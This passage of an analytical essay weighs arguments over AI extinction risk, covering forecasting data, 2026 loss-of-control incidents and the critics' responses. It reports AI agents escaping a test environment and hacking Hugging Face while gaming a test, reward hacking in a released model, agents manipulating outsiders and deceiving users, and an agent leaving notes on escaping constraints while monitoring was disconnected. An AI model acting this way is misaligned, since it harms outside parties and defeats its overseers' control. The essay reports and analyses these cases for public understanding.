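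This is weak evidence against the simplest version of Mueller's charge. With about 60 people in a group, chance alone could produce a gap of some 18 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, so a moderate difference could go unnoticed. Economists who agree to answer monthly questions about AI may also be atypical. Sociologists, historians and STS scholars make the charge most often, but nobody seems to have polled them on extinction with similar care.

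In the 2022 tournament, too, forecasts did not divide by knowledge of AI. Experts on nuclear and biological risk gave AI a median 2% chance of causing extinction by 2100, close to the AI experts' 3%, while the superforecasters' median was 0.38%. The makeup of the groups may explain part of this gap. Figures quoted in a discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* show that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed to the end may also have been unusually committed to the subject, since 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

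In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, hardly changed either side's mind. In *Why They Disagree* (2026), Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for the sources of such disagreement in guests' remarks about AI on 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. They used language models to break each argument into premises and find where optimists and pessimists contradicted each other. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements were about what causes what, 26% were about what will happen, and 11% were about values. Another 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises.

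Koçak and colleagues give the example of two computer scientists. Yann LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with good systems defending people against bad ones, as spam filters do. Roman Yampolskiy, in a separate podcast episode, argued that people can recover from mistakes in cybersecurity but would get no second chance after extinction. Both think extinction would be terrible, and they largely agree about what AI can do today. Podcast guests are not a random sample, and the language models used for the sorting could all miss the same things. But if Koçak and colleagues are right, better evidence could in principle narrow the dispute. Much of what LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about, such as whether countermeasures would arrive in time, also depends on institutions, which neither of them studies.

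### Why nobody has a track record on extinction

Ball complains that Hubinger's figure seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". That is too strict as a general rule. People can make useful probability judgements without a formula, and others can check them, because about one in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives a 10% chance should happen. For extinction, though, nobody can run the check. If it happens, no one will be left to mark the forecasts, and if it doesn't, the result hardly separates the forecasters. Suppose one person puts the risk over the next decade at 10% and another at 0.1%, and an observer thinks each equally likely to be right. After ten years without extinction, the observer's confidence in the first person should fall only to

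0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 47%

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament found almost no correlation between the accuracy of participants' short-range forecasts and their views on long-range risk, including risk from AI. Trusting the people with the best short-range records therefore does little to settle the dispute. Karger and colleagues report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They suspect that people look for evidence that suits them when there is less risk of an embarrassing result. Another possible explanation is that both sides expect much the same in the next few years and really do disagree about what comes afterwards, in which case short-range accuracy couldn't have been used to distinguish them.

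Tiny probabilities are also hard to express. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, than when it asked for percentages. The format presumably affects experts and superforecasters less, but the tournament didn't test how much less.

A record of forecasting AI capabilities still bears indirectly on extinction, because extinction forecasts depend partly on how likely very capable AI is. A superforecaster could have reached an extinction estimate of 0.38% in 2022 by giving a 20% chance to very capable AI this century and a 1.9% chance that such AI would then cause extinction. If AI's progress since then has led her to raise the first figure to 80% and leave the second unchanged, her estimate is now about 1.5%. The forecasts that superforecasters got wrong are therefore a reason for them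 to raise their extinction estimates, but not necessarily to anything near Hubinger's.

Forecasts of accidents will provide a further test. In the panel's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups thought that if such an event happened at all, it was as likely as not to happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly one in three by then. Such an event would show how well forecasters judge the safety of the institutions that use AI, but much less about takeover, because software can crash a power grid without being able to stop people from switching it off.

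## What the loss-of-control incidents of 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left their test environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Booth reported in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026) that the agents were trying to cheat on the test and that the immediate consequences were limited. Other loss-of-control incidents, in which AI agents act outside the limits their operators set, came to light later. Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*, lists two announcements from September, one that OpenAI had found further breaches by its models and another that Google's Gemini models had hacked three companies in May.

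People who believe the extinction claim and people who reject it both cite these cases. Mueller's position is the easiest to check because he made a factual statement about such behaviour months earlier.

### Mueller's statement about production systems

Mueller wrote in 2025 that no scheming (the covert pursuit of goals that a system's operators don't share) or reward hacking had appeared in products in ordinary use. The Hugging Face break-in was plainly reward hacking, but it doesn't contradict Mueller's claim because OpenAI was testing these agents and had lowered their safeguards for the test.

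Reward hacking has appeared in a released product, though in a trivial form. GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something, because a bug in training had rewarded superficial use of the web. Mueller's article came out a month later, but journals publish slowly, so he could hardly have known about this when he wrote it.

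In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for scheming in real use, because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs outside them. They examined transcripts that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They found nearly 700 incidents, and the number of credible ones grew 4.9-fold over the period, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds*. They defined incidents broadly, so a system that openly ignored its user could count as well as one that deceived them. The growth is also hard to interpret. If three times as many people used agents by the end of the period, and each was 1.6 times as likely to post a strange transcript, the count would have risen 4.8-fold without any change in the models.

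METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is a shorter list, with 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone. Neither collection gives a rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble. But the recorded cases show that Mueller's statement is no longer true.

He could still argue that the most alarming case happened in a test, where a company ought to discover faults. In the Hugging Face case, though, the model got out of the test environment and harmed an outside party. Companies also test their most capable models internally before selling them, and one of the models involved in July was unreleased. A clean record in production would therefore reflect older and weaker systems than the ones that worry people.

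The distinction between testing and use is also unclear. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI's own staff were using for real work on long tasks, although no customer had bought it. The model took unwanted actions that pre-deployment tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, added monitoring and then restored limited access.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of five warning levels, starting at level 0 for normal operation. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled evaluations. Level 2 covers isolated production incidents, or several research findings that point to the same problem. In August, the institute's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at level 2. Research findings alone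 can justify that level, so the rating doesn't refute Mueller's wording either, but on this scale a series of failures in testing counts as more than a laboratory curiosity.

### Mueller's post of 1 August

Eleven days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, Mueller (2026) discussed the revival of these fears on the Internet Governance Project's website. He argued that two incompatible narratives have driven AI policy for four years. In one, AI might turn into "an autonomous, omnipotent life form" and destroy everybody, so development should slow down. In the other, the United States is in a race with China and has to speed up.

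Mueller's best point is that the government and the companies try to hold both views. On 2 June an executive order praised light regulation, asked companies to let security agencies review powerful models before release, and promised that the review would not become mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until the ban was lifted at the end of the month. Mueller also mocks the idea of an international effort to pace AI development, because it would need China's cooperation while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips. That combination is awkward, but the United States managed it during the Cold War, when it restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union while negotiating arms control with it.

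Mueller prefers a third narrative, in which AI is one part of a global digital system that spreads under market constraints. He recommends it for focusing on "real-world developments, real costs and benefits, not hopes and fears". Yet his post doesn't analyse the Hugging Face incident, one of the most important developments in AI that summer, though as an internet-governance scholar he could have said a good deal about it. Tech Policy Press had published an internet-governance analysis of the incident in July, which found the agents' behaviour on the open internet more remarkable than their departure from the test environment.

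Calling a fear a narrative also doesn't settle whether it is justified, because a story that suits a company's interests can still describe real events.

### An ordinary firm that cut corners

In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* (2026), Kate Klonick, a law professor at St. John's University in New York, blames the incident on an ordinary firm that cut corners. In her account, OpenAI disabled its own safeguards, misconfigured its containment and exposed another company to harm, with no outside oversight. It then described the failure in a way that made its models sound astonishingly capable, which she regards as criti-hype. She doesn't think OpenAI staged the break-in.

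Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, takes a similar view. In an interview published by the AI Now Institute, she said that "very basic engineering practices" would have prevented the incident. Khlaaf used to audit systems in nuclear plants, which often have no physical connection to the internet, and she told Booth that safety standards at nuclear plants are very different from those at big technology companies.

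Klonick wants companies to report incidents, submit their testing practices to independent audits, meet security standards when they test dangerous abilities, and pay for harm to third parties. She contrasts these measures with the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced the day after OpenAI's disclosure. The bill would require large AI companies to build the ability to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick thinks the problem was a careless company, whereas a kill switch is a remedy for an overly powerful machine. She also warns that bad rules are hard to remove. Her contrast is a little overdrawn, because the bill would also make companies report safety incidents, as she wants.

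Her case for reporting is very strong. Booth found that no law required OpenAI to disclose the break-in. New laws in California and New York require companies to report critical incidents only if the incidents risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These thresholds exclude the small failures that an industry could learn from with the least harm. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said that the version the legislature first passed would have covered the break-in, and that lobbying by OpenAI and others weakened it.

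Liability suits a break-in better than a catastrophe, since a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $500 billion considers a test with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm to everyone is

$10 trillion × 0.001 = $10 billion

but the most the firm can expect to pay is

$500 billion × 0.001 = $0.5 billion

Liability would therefore give it only a twentieth of the incentive it should have. It would have no incentive from liability to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to sue. Audits and security standards don't have this weakness, since they apply before the damage is done.

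The institutional reading is often meant to make people less afraid of AI, but it can make them more afraid. If simple precautions would have prevented the break-in and one of the world's leading AI companies didn't take them, the existence of a precaution is poor evidence that anyone will take it.

A second case suggests that carelessness in pursuit of profit isn't the whole explanation. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that looks for dangerous behaviour in models before they reach the public. During one of its permitted tests, a Claude agent tried to manipulate people outside the test. Scientific American reports that the agents hadn't broken out, because AISI had given them internet access, and that AISI had misconfigured some of their instructions. AISI also had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. Yet in some runs the agents exceeded their instructions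 even when they could have completed the task as intended. AISI made mistakes like those Klonick attributes to an ordinary firm, though it had no product to advertise and no competitor to beat, which Perrow's theory of normal accidents would predict better than a theory about greed.

### The language of rogue agents

Several critics objected to how people described the incidents. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that phrases such as "rogue agency" and "clandestine coordination" belong to a mythology that misdirects public concern and misleads lawmakers. He makes the same complaint about "hallucination", the usual word for a language model's false statements. The word implies that the model normally perceives the truth and has temporarily stopped, but a model produces true and false sentences by the same process.

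Others say this language affects who gets blamed. Fortune (2026) points out that if people believe agents act autonomously, the people who build them seem less responsible. The writer Eryk Salvaggio develops this argument in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*. He accepts that nobody told the agents to hack Hugging Face, but argues that people chose to train a model to find security flaws, remove its restraints and leave it unwatched. He calls a description that omits those choices a "system from nowhere".

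In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle give a sociological reason for a similar view. They dispute the assumption that agency belongs purely to an individual system. On this approach, an explanation of the break-in would have to include the test, the company and the people who set the agents' task, as well as the model.

The July incident can be described without loaded words. OpenAI ran software with no person directing each step, and the software took actions that nobody had authorised and got into another company's computers. This description is less dramatic than "jailbreak", but it would worry a security officer just as much. Sinha is right that "rogue" suggests a mind in revolt, and better words would help the public understand what happened, but they wouldn't make the software easier to control.

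Casey Newton made this reply in Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, published the same week as Klonick's article. He granted that treating models as if they had human intentions can excuse the people who built them. But a firm can be responsible for a system it doesn't fully control, and he thought the attack showed both the firm's responsibility and its lack of full control. He was answering users of the social network Bluesky, some of whom called the break-in a marketing stunt, and their arguments were easier to rebut than Klonick's or Sinha's. His reply also applies to Klonick and Sinha, though Klonick could accept most of it.

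The law in many places has long held someone who keeps a tiger liable for the harm it does, even if she took every reasonable care, because nobody can fully control a tiger. A court could hold OpenAI liable in the same way without deciding whether its agents have intentions, so people who want companies to pay don't need to deny that the agents acted unpredictably.

### What Kapoor and Narayanan revised

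The most useful response from the sceptics was *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan 2026), published in September. In their original case for AI as a normal technology, Narayanan and Kapoor had placed AI's risks mainly at deployment. They now admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they underrated jaggedness, the unevenness of AI's abilities across tasks, and so underestimated how quickly AI could improve in a field such as hacking.

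Jaggedness matters because an average can hide a dangerous skill. If a system scores 40 out of 100 on nine tasks and 95 on hacking, its average is only 45.5.

Their mistake about precautions matters more for the wider dispute. They are two of the best-informed critics of AI hype, and they underestimated the danger because they misjudged how institutions behave. Mueller accuses technologists of judging society badly, but these critics had studied the history of technology closely and still expected companies to be more careful than they were. Vaughan's work on the Challenger launch was a good reason to expect less care.

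Kapoor and Narayanan still disagree with much of the AI safety community about the remedy. Many in that community saw the break-in as a failure of alignment, while many security specialists saw it as a failure to take basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it mainly a security problem and think an extra dollar would do more good spent on control, their name for security measures that restrict and monitor agents. They argue that control methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but that more capable agents will need better ones. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up if companies and governments invest in it. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network was less hopeful, and told Booth that people should also prepare for the possibility that the best available practices won't be enough.

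Kapoor and Narayanan say their continuity hypothesis held up best. Agents' misbehaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public also reacted fiercely to fairly small harms. If dangerous abilities always arrive this gradually, people will have many chances to respond.

The facts so far fit the critiques, but people know only about the incidents that agents failed to hide, so these incidents can't be used to estimate how often agents hide their behaviour successfully. Google announced in September what its models had done in May, so even clumsy behaviour can take four months to become public.

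A warning also helps only if somebody acts on it. An anonymous OpenAI employee told Booth that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while". OpenAI restored access to the model its staff were using, under closer monitoring, several weeks before it published its account of that model in July. But the models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which the same employee said nobody monitored by default. OpenAI had learned the lesson in one part of the company but not in another, and Sagan found a similar pattern in the organisations that handled nuclear weapons.

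### What the incidents imply for each step

The incidents support the first step of the extinction claim, that somebody builds very capable AI, but only for hacking. Platformer reported that safety experts thought OpenAI's models had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's own rules, at which it had promised to halt further development. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported a month later that OpenAI was rewriting those rules and pausing some of its training. Carlsmith's argument also requires superior planning, research and persuasion, and a break-in by an AI model is weak evidence about most of these.

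The incidents most strengthen the second step, in which AI pursues goals that nobody intended. People gave the July agents their task, as Mueller would insist, but nobody set the intermediate goal of breaking in. This is a small instance of what Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis predicts. It falls well short of Thorstad's third claim, that AI would pursue power until humanity had permanently lost it.

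Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) see much more in the same events. Their post *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for the anniversary of the book of that name, describes swarms of agents that acquired resources, chose leaders, investigated their own mortality and sacrificed themselves. Salvaggio would object to nearly every verb in that description. If it is accurate, though, the self-sacrifice is evidence against an inbuilt will to survive, but Bostrom's argument doesn't need AI to have one.

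Evidence is weakest for the third step, where AI gains enough power to resist correction. The Foundation for American Innovation pointed out that the agents never moved their own software off OpenAI's computers. OpenAI was also able to pause its training afterwards. Most worryingly, a Reuters report quoted by Platformer said that one agent had apparently left notes for later versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests. Reuters could not establish a link to the July attack. Interfering with oversight is a step towards resisting correction, but it is far short of surviving a determined attempt to switch the system off.

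The incidents give mixed evidence on whether society would stop a dangerous AI. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible, and Congress had a bill within a day of OpenAI's admission. But OpenAI was slow to notice, and no law required it to tell anyone. The authorities were also responding to an attack that was already over, which is much easier than stopping one still spreading.

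The multiplication in the four-step chain explains why both sides could claim support. Take someone who thought each step had an even chance, for a total of about 6%. If the incidents persuade her to raise the second step to 80%, her total becomes

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10%

A sceptic who agreed with her except in giving the third step a 1% chance would have started at about 0.13%. After the same revision he would be at

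0.5 × 0.8 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.2%

Both have learned the same thing about AI's behaviour and have raised their estimates by the same proportion. She now puts the chance of extinction by this route at one in ten. He puts it at one in five hundred and can reasonably say the incidents have hardly changed his mind. He would raise his estimate much further only if an incident showed agents keeping themselves running after their operators had tried to stop them.
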